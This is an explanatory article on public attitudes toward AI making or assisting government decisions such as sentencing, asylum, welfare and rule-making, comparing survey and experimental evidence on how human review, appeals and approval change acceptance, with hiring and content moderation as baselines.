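# Public acceptance of AI in coercive and foundational government decisions, and how human review changes it

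## The decisions, the forms of human review and what acceptance measures

Public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in government is the extent to which people think it permissible for software to make official decisions or help officials make them. Governments have automated routine calculations such as tax bills for decades. Newer systems assess people, estimating whether a suspect will reoffend or whether a claimant's circumstances justify a payment. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies run between 2014 and 2023, and found that support varies widely with the domain and the task.

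People accept AI more readily for some official decisions than for others, and usually more readily when a human makes the final decision. The size of these differences is hard to measure because "a human makes the final decision" can describe several quite different arrangements, and "accept" can refer to several different questions.

### Six decisions

Content removal and hiring are often private decisions, and they serve here mainly as a baseline for state decisions. In November 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Automated systems at Meta, Instagram's owner, removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, according to *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta restored the video only after the Board took up the case. A platform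 can enforce such a decision only on its own service, and it can reverse the decision by restoring the post. But restoring a post doesn't recover the audience it would have had, and the Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) points out that much of the value of such footage lies in the first hours and days.

In hiring, the employer decides, and a rejected applicant loses a chance at a job. Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in the US discrimination suit *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), alleges that companies using Workday's recruitment platform rejected all of his more than 100 applications. He says he sent one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. The suit was still running in July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. An employer can reconsider a rejection until someone else has the job, and the applicant can still apply elsewhere.

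In welfare cases, the state makes the decision. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a typical case in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, in which a system profiles a claimant, works out whether they qualify for a benefit and sets the amount. The claimant could lose income and perhaps a home, and although an agency that finds its mistake can pay the arrears, it cannot undo an eviction.

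Asylum decisions carry heavier losses. Suppose a journalist flees arrest at home and asks another country for protection. An immigration official, or a court on appeal, decides whether the fear is well founded. After a refusal the state can detain and deport the applicant, and if the refusal was wrong, a correction may come too late to matter. (Choosing where to settle refugees whom a country has already admitted is a different and milder decision.)

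In sentencing, a judge fixes the punishment and the state carries it out, by force if necessary. A court can quash a sentence but cannot give back the time served. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, describes a software tool used at an earlier stage of criminal justice. Police in Durham, England, began using it in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers then chose between custody and rehabilitation.

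Unlike the other five decisions, rule-making does not apply to a single person. A parliament or an agency decides, and the result binds everybody until a later vote changes it. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, used the European Union's annual budget as their case. This is a fairly mild example, since a budget mostly distributes money and doesn't forbid anything.

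A coercive decision is one the state can enforce against a person's will, such as a prison sentence or removal from the country. A foundational decision sets the rules everyone lives under, such as a law or regulation. Welfare decisions are a borderline case of coercion. An agency enforces a refusal by not paying, but it can also recover money it has already paid.

Coercive decisions are usually also high-stakes and irreversible, so it is hard to tell which of these features people object to. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans to rate uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and to tick whether each use was risky. The table gives their results for five of the six decisions and for two other uses that help separate the effects of these features.

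| Use of AI, as respondents read it | Mean acceptability (1–7) | Share calling it risky |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing AI to determine criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% |
| Allowing an AI robot to perform surgical procedures without a human doctor present | 1.90 | 96% |
| Relying on AI to decide asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% |
| Allowing AI to draft new political policies | 2.62 | 69% |
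| Allowing AI to make hiring decisions without human review | 2.73 | 64% |
| Using AI to determine eligibility for government benefits and services | 3.59 | 49% |
| Using AI to automatically issue traffic tickets and minor legal penalties | 3.70 | 55% |

Among the five rows other than surgery and traffic tickets, the order of acceptability is exactly the reverse of the order of risk, so those rows cannot show whether people dislike state force or dangerous mistakes. The other two rows are weak evidence that stakes explain much of the difference. A traffic fine is coercive but small, and people mind it about as little as a benefits decision, while unattended robot surgery involves no coercion and scores almost as badly as sentencing. The evidence is weak because each participant saw 12 items, so roughly 70 people rated each one, and the wordings are not parallel. The sentencing and hiring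 items rule out human review, but the asylum, policy and benefits items leave it open, so a respondent could picture an official checking the benefits claim but not the prison term.

### Who looks at the case, and when

In a hypothetical welfare claim, a woman loses her job and applies for housing support. Her declared income does not match the tax record because her last employer paid her late. Her claim could proceed in five ways.

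| Arrangement | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| Full automation | The system finds the mismatch, refuses the claim and sends the letter. No official opens the file. |
| AI decision with a human able to intervene | The system decides by default. An official monitors the flow and can stop or change a decision, but looks at this one only if something draws attention to it. |
| Human approval | The system proposes a refusal. Nothing takes effect until an official approves it. |
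| AI advice | An official decides the claim after seeing the system's recommendation. |
| Human only | An official decides from the file, with no recommendation. |

Engineers and lawyers often use other terms for these forms of review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the human as "in the loop" (approving each decision), "on the loop" (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or "over the loop" (setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance). For a claimant, a human over the loop amounts to full automation, because nobody reads her file, though somebody may review the overall refusal rate.

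Monitoring helps her only if her case stands out. The EDPS gives a nearly identical example, in which income records conflict with declared income, and says a well-designed system should alert an official and hand over the case. It also warns that many systems have no way to do this, even when they register high uncertainty.

Human approval and AI advice look similar on paper, but they require different things of the official. Under approval, the official only has to let the AI's answer through, whereas under advice, the official has to reach a decision, using the AI's answer as one input. Habit can weaken this distinction. Durham's officers had full authority to ignore the risk score, but according to the EDPS, they frequently followed it in practice. Human approval without any real examination of the case is nominal review, and a survey respondent who reads "a human approves each decision"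 cannot tell whether the agency's review would be nominal.

An appeal to a human happens only after an AI decision has taken effect, and only if the affected person asks. The woman in the example would go without support until somebody looked at her case. If a bank's system sets a credit limit and a person examines the case only when the customer challenges it, the ICO's guidance counts the decision as solely automated. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on constitutional law, notes that EU rules on content moderation also bring in a human reviewer only after the decision. An appeal may not reach a person at all, as the Instagram user found when a complaint about the software was rejected automatically. Researchers who offer people "a right to appeal" in an experiment therefore need to say who would hear the appeal.

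### Acceptance, trust, fairness and legitimacy

Acceptance is a person's statement that a given use of AI is permissible. Eriksson and colleagues measured it about as directly as a survey can, by asking how "acceptable or unacceptable" a use is. Their question doesn't measure whether respondents would choose the system for themselves or expect it to work well.

Trust concerns that expectation. Researchers usually measure it by asking how confident people are in a system's reliability, competence or integrity, with questions such as "How confident are you that this system would assess a claim correctly?" Someone can trust a system to be accurate and still think it should not sentence people. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) also distinguishes trust from observed reliance, which is what people do when they have a system in front of them.

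Perceived fairness is a judgement about how a procedure treats people. Starke and Lünich asked whether the budget process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Perceived legitimacy is the judgement that a decision-maker has the right to decide, whether or not one likes the result. Few researchers ask about that right directly. Starke and Lünich measured one aspect of legitimacy by asking respondents whether "people like me could influence the decision-making process", an item based on a particular theory of what makes government legitimate.

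These answers can differ within one study. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) records fairness, trust, objectivity and support separately. For hiring algorithms, the two gender groups differed slightly in trust but not detectably in their judgements of fairness. In the experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a description of AI's benefits in routine tasks raised trust in government but weakened people's sense of control. A finding that people "trust" an AI tribunal is therefore weak evidence that they would accept one. Reviews do not always separate these measures. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), for example, groups research on "trust, perception, and legitimacy" under one heading.

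### The review effect

The review effect is the difference in acceptance of the same decision with and without a human reviewer. In one experiment, for example, Starke and Lünich told one group that politicians alone would set the EU budget, another that an AI system alone would, and a third that the system would propose a budget for politicians to pass. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending.

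Respondents then rated, from 1 to 5, whether they accepted the decision, agreed with it and were satisfied by it. Politicians' approval raised the combined score by 0.37 points over AI alone, a little over a third of a standard deviation, and brought it level with politicians alone. Approval also raised ratings of fairness by 0.28 points. It raised ratings of whether citizens had any say by 0.23 points, which closed only about half of the gap between AI alone and politicians alone. Starke and Lünich found no significant gain in ratings of whether the budget would achieve its goals. Even within a single experiment, then, the effect of human review depends on what respondents are asked to rate.

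Averaging across studies makes this worse, because the studies often vary different things. One compares full automation with human approval, which isolates the effect of adding a reviewer. Another compares full automation with a human working alone, which measures the effect of replacing the AI. A third adds a right of appeal. In the budget experiment, replacing the AI with politicians and adding politicians to the AI had nearly the same effect on acceptance of the decision (0.35 and 0.37). But replacing the AI had about twice as much effect on citizens' say as adding politicians did (0.49 against 0.23). Pooling the two comparisons would therefore be roughly right for acceptance but badly misleading for citizens' say.

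Respondents also seem to assume human involvement that a description leaves out. When asked how large a role politicians played, people in the AI-only group gave an average of 2.63 out of 5, although the text described no role for politicians in the decision. The average in the approval group was 3.41. This assumption probably makes the measured effects of human review smaller than they would be if everyone took the text literally.

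### What each kind of study can show

In a survey, everyone answers the same questions. With a good sample, the answers can be used to estimate how many people hold a view at a given time, but they reveal little about why, and they depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence, even when told to assume that it decides more accurately than humans. This assumption removes one obvious reason for saying no. The participants don't represent the world's public, since 67% were under 35 and all were recruited through an online platform.

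The budget study is a vignette experiment, in which randomly assigned groups read short descriptions that differ in one detail. Any gap between the groups' average answers must therefore come from that detail or from chance. The 572 respondents were volunteers from a German online panel, and 59% had a tertiary education, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the absolute scores. Because the survey took place in April 2019, neither is strong evidence of how people would answer now.

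In a conjoint experiment, each respondent compares pairs of imaginary systems that differ in many features, such as the stakes, the error rate, the human's role and the chance of appeal. The researcher varies the features at random and estimates how much each one changes people's choices on average. This is the best of the four designs for separating the effect of coercion from those of stakes and irreversibility, because it can include combinations that are rare in practice, such as a severe penalty that is easy to reverse. But a respondent who must pick one of two systems may dislike both, so the results only rank the systems unless the researcher also asks whether each one is acceptable.

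In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The results show what people might think after time and information that most of the public never gets. Without a comparison group that skips the discussions, the organisers cannot tell whether the discussions or the news changed people's minds.

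## What surveys find when people can choose how much a human controls

A survey that offers only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" lumps together people who want no AI in the courtroom and people who would accept it if a judge checked its work. A few surveys separate the two groups by letting people choose between AI alone, some mixture of AI and human, and no AI. Hardly anyone chooses AI alone. The share who want no AI varies much more, and it limits how far human review can raise acceptance, because review can only persuade people who would accept some use of AI in the decision.

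### How many people rule AI out

The highest refusal rates come from Global Dialogues Round 9, the 2026 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project. In that survey, 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. The project's summary gives no breakdown of the remaining answers, which may have come from people who would let AI sentence offenders on its own, people who would want a judge to approve each sentence, or people who weren't sure.

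In the National AI Opinion Monitor, a recurring US survey, people could choose a middle position on how much a human controls. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the latest results, from 5,154 adults surveyed online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. The researchers asked about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure.

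| Role for AI | Hiring | Parole |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the final decision without human supervision | under 10% | under 10% |
| Assists, but doesn't make the final decision | 34% | 26% |
| None | 45–54% | 45–54% |

The bottom row gives the range across all five decisions, so the figure for parole could be anywhere in that range. Even if it is 54%, the parole column adds up to less than 90%, so more than one person in ten must have given some other answer, presumably that they didn't know.

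Parole is the closest of the five to sentencing, since it determines whether the state keeps holding a prisoner by force. Fewer people would let AI assist with parole than with hiring, but only by 8 points.

Wider use of AI doesn't seem to have made people much more willing to let it make decisions. Rutgers University found that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50% in November 2024. Although 46% were confident that AI would act in the public interest, fewer than a quarter as many would let it make any of the five decisions unsupervised. A year earlier, according to Rutgers University's *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*, between 7% and 9% of the state's residents would have let AI make the final decision in the same five cases. One state is a poor baseline for the whole country, but the two sets of figures show no sign that acceptance rose.

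*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two Swiss surveys, one of 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and one of 1,488 people in the summer of 2023, after it. Respondents picked the best way to make each of seven decisions, and their options included two middle levels of human control. The decisions were detecting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing applicants to interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. The table averages the answers over all seven.

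| Best way to make the decision | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides independently | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, but a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides after advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Responses differed widely between decisions, which the average does not show. For the most consequential decisions, such as prisoner release, Baumann and colleagues found in 2023 that about 40% wanted only a human to decide. That is not far below the 45–54% among Americans. The 70.6% from Global Dialogues is much higher than either, but its interpretation depends on what people meant by "never".

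### The most that human review could add

Suppose a share *N* of the public would reject AI in a given decision under any arrangement, and a share *A* would accept it with no human involved. Adding a human reviewer can raise acceptance from *A* to at most 1 − *N*, so the review effect is at most 1 − *N* − *A*.

If *N* is 70.6% for sentencing, a judge's approval could win over at most 29.4% of respondents, and fewer if some of them would already accept AI alone. For rule-making, the same calculation gives at most 34.2%. On these numbers, no form of human review could lead a majority to accept AI in either decision.

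But the bound holds only if respondents who answered "never" meant never under any arrangement. The statement was about AI *setting* the sentence, and when a judge reads an AI's proposal and then passes sentence, people would naturally say the judge set it. A respondent could consistently answer "never" and still accept the AI's proposal.

The Swiss survey suggests that many people who object to AI making a decision still want it to play some part. Baumann and colleagues also asked respondents how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions. In 2023, 52.1% of the answers were "rather not acceptable" or "not acceptable at all". When the same people chose the best way to make each decision, only 25.5% of their answers were for a human alone, and 1.1% were "don't know". Even if all of those answers came from people who had objected to an AI decision, nearly half of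 the objections came from people who wanted AI to have some role. By the same calculation, at least one in nine of the "not acceptable at all" answers, which made up 30.1% of the total, came from people who wanted AI involved. Both figures are minimums, but they are averages over the seven decisions, and people may be less flexible about prisons than about insurance premiums.

So 29.4% isn't a reliable upper limit. The American figures give a firmer one because respondents could say that AI shouldn't be used at all. Between 45% and 54% said this about parole decisions, which means human control could bring acceptance of AI in those decisions to between 46% and 55% at most.

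The American respondents' choices fall well short of that. If everyone who would let AI make parole decisions alone would also let it assist, then giving a human the final decision raises acceptance by 26 points, from under 10% to under 36%. For hiring, it raises acceptance by 34 points, to under 44%. Acceptance more than triples in both cases but stays below half, and the gain is smaller for parole, a coercive decision, than for hiring, a private one.

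These gains are for AI advice, where an official makes the decision. The gain could be smaller when an official only approves the AI's answer, because someone who would let software inform a parole board might not want the board simply to sign off on what the software decides.

### Advice, approval and who the human is

Respondents in a 2023 Swiss survey could partly express that difference. 40.6% preferred a human who decides with AI's advice, and 26.1% preferred an AI whose decisions a human checks. The second option is close to human approval, since the human "should always check the decision". But the wording leaves open whether the decision waits for the check, so some respondents may have pictured an official correcting mistakes after the decision letters had gone out.

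The Swiss percentages are a good guide to people's first choices, but people also accept arrangements they wouldn't choose. In 2023, people rated an AI decision acceptable in about 31.5% of answers, but named AI alone as the best way to decide in only 6.7%. Similarly, many of those who preferred AI advice might put up with human approval. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much each form of review would add to acceptance.

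Between the two waves, the share wanting only a human to decide rose by 7.5 points. Support for AI decisions with a human check fell by just over half as much, and no other option had a statistically significant change. The totals don't track individuals, so these figures could mean that people who once found a human check reassuring no longer did, or that some people moved from the check to AI advice while others moved from advice to a human alone.

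The preference for human control also grew for less serious decisions. On a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (a human alone), the average answer rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans. Baumann and colleagues suspect that news stories about chatbots' errors and biases contributed. Two surveys 17 months apart cannot test that explanation or show whether Swiss opinion has changed since.

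In Global Dialogues, the human in control is often the respondent rather than an official. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people how they wanted their community to reach decisions, 49.7% preferred to decide for themselves, with an AI to explain the issues. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, and 8.4% wanted a human to do so. From the citizen's side, an official who approves an AI's decisions is a human deciding on their behalf. Support for AI that helps people decide for themselves is therefore weak evidence that they would welcome an official who approves an AI's refusals in a benefits office.

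Support fell as the AI's output came closer to being a rule. While 38.0% said AI should look for common ground between people "whenever it might be useful", 13.5% would use the common ground it found as the basis for new policy or rules. Doubts about AI's competence don't fully explain this reluctance, since 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. That is about ten times the share who wanted an AI to decide for their community.

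Respondents could also vote on one another's reasons. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decision because humans, unlike the AI, have to live with it. Taken literally, that argument also counts against a judge, who doesn't serve the sentence. Most people who agreed probably meant humans in general, and if so, even a reviewer with nothing at stake would satisfy them.

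### The task as well as the reviewer

Support depends on the kind of work as well as the human's role. In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) measured support in the UK and Japan for AI in simple administrative tasks, in complex decision-making and in public administration overall. People in both countries were fairly open to AI in routine work but less supportive of it in complex or discretionary decisions. Baseline support was higher in Japan, though people there were also more cautious, and attitudes in the UK divided more along ideological lines.

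Low acceptance of AI may be due to the complexity of a decision rather than its coerciveness. Criminal sentencing and asylum rulings are both coercive and hard to get right, so opposition to AI in them could reflect either feature. People reacted mildly to automated traffic fines, which are coercive but simple. This suggests that complexity or stakes explain low acceptance better than coercion does, but it is one item in one survey.

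Evidence from policing points the same way. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac University, observed that Americans in the university's 2025 poll on AI opposed its use for jobs, loans and health care but were more open to it in policing and facial recognition, "possibly because it is seen ...". If state force alone put people off, they should oppose AI in policing too. But a face match gives officers a lead to follow up and doesn't punish anyone by itself. People who never expect to be suspects may also see only the benefit.

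People's answers also vary with their opinion of the government. Pickering and colleagues found that trust in government consistently predicted acceptance of AI in administration, while trust in other people mattered less. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports a similar pattern: people who are confident about how public bodies handle data are more optimistic about government AI. Both findings are correlations, but someone who rejects AI in complex cases may be judging the ministry as well as the software, and adding a ministry official as a reviewer might do little to change that person's mind.

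In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, looked for the reasons behind such judgements. They showed Americans otherwise identical decisions about employment and unemployment, some made by a human and some by an algorithm. Respondents judged the algorithm more harshly, a difference the researchers call the algorithmic penalty. Respondents thought the algorithm was more prone to error and less transparent than a human, but they saw no consistent difference in bias. The penalty measures the effect of replacing a human with an algorithm, so it doesn't show what a human reviewer would add.

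Seven in ten of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents refused AI sentencing even when told to assume it was accurate. If doubts about accuracy cause much of the penalty, such a guarantee should remove much of it. Accuracy may matter less to people when the decision is about prison than when it is about a job, or respondents may not have believed the guarantee. A comparison group that answered the same question without the guarantee would show how many people it persuaded.

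### How wording and samples move the figures

The surveys used very different descriptions of AI. Baumann and colleagues told respondents to think of systems already in use, such as Alexa, self-driving cars and shopping recommendations, and not of "unrealistic" ones that surpass human intelligence. Respondents in Global Dialogues had to assume that AI makes better decisions than humans, yet they refused it more often. The decisions, samples and answer options also differed, so this doesn't show that the more flattering description caused more people to refuse.

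Offering "never" as an answer brings out firm refusals that a milder word such as "unacceptable" would hide, but it can also attract people whose real position is "not without a judge" if that option is missing. The number of middle options probably matters too, because people who are unsure may settle on a compromise when they see one. Two of the four arrangements offered to Swiss respondents combined AI with a human, and together they received 66.7% of the answers in 2023. Americans were offered one middle position, and 26% to 34% chose it for parole and hiring.

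Small changes in what the AI does can also change people's answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of AI in hiring* records a large majority against AI making the final hiring decision but more mixed views on AI reviewing applications. According to Tech Brew's *Survey finds most Americans say no to use of AI in hiring* (2023), more than 70% of the roughly 11,000 adults in that survey opposed letting AI make the final decision. This is compatible with the Rutgers finding that fewer than 10% would allow it. For example, 72% could oppose it and 8% support it, with the other 20% undecided.

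In a survey by the consulting firm BCG (2026), nearly two-thirds of respondents wanted human oversight built into digital government services. Oversight seems to have no drawbacks unless the question mentions a longer wait or a higher cost, and people who want it may still accept a service without it. The figure therefore shows that oversight is popular, but it can't be used to estimate how much human review changes acceptance.

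Earlier survey questions can affect later answers. People became more sceptical about algorithms as Treyger and colleagues showed them more algorithmic decisions, especially if the decisions seemed unfair. A questionnaire that opens with a wrongful rejection could therefore lower acceptance in every answer that follows.

Global Dialogues also differs from an ordinary poll because participants spend 15 to 60 minutes in an online session that includes deliberation, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. Some may therefore have read other people's arguments before they answered. The recruiting firm Prolific says it stratified the sample by sex and country where it had many participants, but filled places first come, first served in regions where people were harder to reach. Round 9 averaged only 16 participants per country. The Collective Intelligence Project's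 *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes the participants in earlier rounds as "a representative sample of the globe", but in its account of Round 9 the project warns that the sample is young, urban and digitally engaged.

With so few people in each country, the mix of regions could considerably affect the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI, while North America and Europe are more sceptical. A sample with more Indonesians and fewer Germans might well have produced fewer refusals. But many people evidently like AI in general and still don't want it deciding criminal sentences. Gallup found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

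The Rutgers researchers surveyed volunteers from an online panel and weighted the sample to match the US population by age, education, region and several other traits. They didn't list political party among those traits, and Republicans have recently overtaken Democrats in confidence that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident of this. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. A sample with ten points too many Republicans and ten too few Democrats would still have overstated overall confidence by only about one point.

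Acceptance of AI varies modestly with education and much more with the type of decision. In the 2023 Swiss survey, university graduates, who made up 47% of the sample before weighting, were more accepting of AI than other people. With other traits held equal, they rated AI decisions about 0.3 points higher on the five-point scale than people with only a general education. Baumann and colleagues report that only about 3% of respondents would accept AI ending a patient's therapy without human oversight, while around 40% found it entirely acceptable for AI to detect fake news.

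## Experiments on content removal and hiring

Experiments measure the review effect more directly than surveys do, and content removal and hiring are good places to start because companies already automate much of both. Facebook removed about 4 million pieces of content for hate speech in the first quarter of 2019, more than human moderators could have handled alone, as Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Common sense or censorship*. Among US organisations, the share using AI for human-resources tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, according to figures cited by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*

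If people care as much about having a human reviewer in content removal and hiring as in sentencing, the state's use of force can't be the main reason they want one.

Governments are involved in both content removal and hiring. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, a national authority can order a platform to take down a post within an hour, and governments are large employers. But in the experiments on content removal, the platform enforces its own rules, so the results don't show how people would react to software carrying out an official's order.

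### Removing a post

In April 2020, Gonçalves and colleagues showed 2,870 people in the US, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing profanity or hate speech, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it. For each participant, the moderator was either an employee called John (Joost in the Dutch version, Pedro in the Portuguese) or an algorithm called ModerHate. Participants then rated the decision on seven-point scales. The legitimacy scale included the statement that the moderator "has the right to evaluate posts".

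Participants rated employee and algorithmic moderators almost the same. When the notice about a profane post gave no reason, the employee scored 0.02 points higher than the algorithm on legitimacy, with a standard error of 0.10, so a true gap of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The gaps in fairness and trust were about as small. The algorithm scored higher on transparency when the notice gave no reason (4.90 against 4.66), but a specific explanation closed that gap. The content of the post mattered far more than the moderator, with participants rating the removal of hate speech 0.92 points higher on outcome fairness than the removal of profanity.

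Every removal in this experiment was correct, because the post contained the content described in the notice. People tend to judge algorithms harshly for mistakes, and ModerHate made none. Gonçalves and colleagues warn that people could prefer one kind of moderator when the outcome is uncertain.

Their comparison also leaves out joint moderation by a human and an AI, the arrangement that matters most for the review effect. *When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) included it in an experiment with 676 people and 18 versions of a moderation system. People trusted AI as much as humans, but this depended on which assumptions about machines the AI label brought to mind. They trusted it more when they could give it feedback.

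A separate experiment on hate speech by Wang et al. gives a more direct answer. Its 478 participants found removals equally trustworthy, and were equally willing to accept them, whether an AI, a human or both had made the decision. The one exception was that they found joint decisions more trustworthy than human ones when the platform explained the decision and the hate speech targeted Muslims rather than gay people. That is a benefit of adding AI to a human decision, not an effect of human review. The experiment had roughly 160 people for each kind of moderator, so it could easily have missed an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, but it showed no sign of a large one.

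People do sometimes object to AI moderators. Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (*Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, 2022) found that participants in a two-day simulation of a social network trusted moderation by AI less than moderation by other users, and thought the system less accountable. These results could differ from those of the ModerHate experiment because some of the comments were ambiguous, or because the alternative to AI was a fellow user rather than an employee.

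Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, chose posts that people disagreed about. They showed each of 93 US Facebook users four decisions, one attributed to each of four processes: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. They chose at random whether each decision left the post up. Participants answered five questions about each process, including whether it should be "the authority making moderation decisions", and the combined score had a 20-point range.

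Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms. Contractors scored 0.78 points higher and juries 0.13, but neither difference was statistically significant. The preference for humans over algorithms was therefore clear only for experts, even though the description said little about what the experts knew. None of these groups was reviewing an algorithm's work, but the result suggests that a platform might gain little legitimacy by having a contractor approve the AI's removals.

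When Pan and colleagues asked participants to compare the processes directly, 51% named the algorithm as the most impartial and 9% named the contractor. Participants were split on trust, with 30% trusting the algorithm most and 34% trusting it least. Among the 28 people who trusted it most, about three made their support conditional on checks and balances and two on an appeal to a human, so human review evidently wasn't most people's first thought.

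Moving from the strongest disagreement with the decision to the strongest agreement raised the legitimacy score by about 7.4 points, four times the gap between experts and algorithms. The differences between processes didn't detectably depend on whether participants liked the result, although with a sample of 93, only a strong dependence would have shown up.

### Choosing an applicant

Human involvement has a much clearer effect in hiring. *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments on an online work platform. In the first, 249 people imagined applying for a job that suited them. One group read that the hiring manager would screen the CVs, another that an algorithm would screen them without the manager's intervention, and a third that the manager would screen them with an algorithm's help.

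On a scale from 0 to 10, the average fairness ratings were 7.95 for the manager alone, 3.79 for the algorithm alone and 4.97 for the manager with an algorithm. Adding a manager to the algorithm therefore raised the rating by about 1.2 points, or 0.4 standard deviations. That is similar to the gain in acceptance when politicians approved an AI's proposal for the EU budget. However, it closed only 28% of the gap between the algorithm alone and the manager alone, while approval closed the whole gap in the budget experiment.

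A study with a much better sample found more favourable views of AI advice. In July 2021, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, asked about 3,900 people drawn at random from the German population how fair they found hypothetical decisions. The hiring scenarios covered taking on an employee and dismissing one during the probation period, and other scenarios involved banks, prisons and employment agencies. Across the four settings, people thought a human decision based on an AI's recommendation was fairer than a decision by an algorithm alone, and about as fair as a mainly human decision.

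These results may differ because the studies gave the human different roles. Lavanchy and colleagues' hiring manager read the CVs without any software. In Kern and colleagues' mainly human arrangement, a computer program still gathered the information, sometimes from the internet, and an employee compared the cases. Respondents who disliked the software could therefore object to it in both of their arrangements with a human. Kern and colleagues also found that the preference for human oversight varied between settings, so their overall result may not apply exactly to hiring.

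*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) asked 2,100 people in Hungary about hypothetical decisions in medicine, hiring, transport and financial investment. One randomly chosen group read about decisions with human involvement, and the other read about decisions supported by automated AI. People trusted the decisions with human involvement more in every domain except investment. The gap was smaller among people who understood AI well, had few worries about privacy or had an open personality. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a human reviewer to an AI that would otherwise decide alone.

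Wang and colleagues come closest to isolating that effect. In their conjoint experiment, 1,919 US job seekers each chose eight times between two hiring systems that varied at random in six features. The table shows how much each change raised the probability that people would choose a system.

| Change to the hiring system | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +28.7 |
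| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Applicants can request a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

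Having a human make the decision increased applicants' preference for a system about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. The option to appeal to a human had a little over half that effect. Applicants had to choose one of two systems, so these effects aren't comparable with the 34-point gain in acceptance for hiring in the Rutgers survey. However, the features ranked in a similar order when applicants rated each system's acceptability on a five-point scale.

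In the second row of the table, AI screens applicants first and a human sees only those who pass, so the AI alone rejects the others. Surprisingly, this arrangement kept about 90% of the benefit of having a human decide on everyone. Perhaps applicants cared who had the final authority, or perhaps they saw the words "human decides" and didn't realize that anyone the AI rejected would never reach that human. Either way, an employer could win much of the approval that comes with human involvement even if no human looks at most of the rejections.

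People's preference for a human did not grow as the AI made more mistakes, which suggests that they don't want one mainly to catch errors. A human added 28.5 points when the AI wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. The value of an appeal hardly changed either, although an appeal is the most obvious remedy for a wrongful rejection. Wang and colleagues think applicants may value these procedures partly for their own sake, as a sign of respect. They also acknowledge that applicants may doubt an appeal would work in a system that makes so many errors. As in the BCG survey, the choices did not mention that human review takes time.

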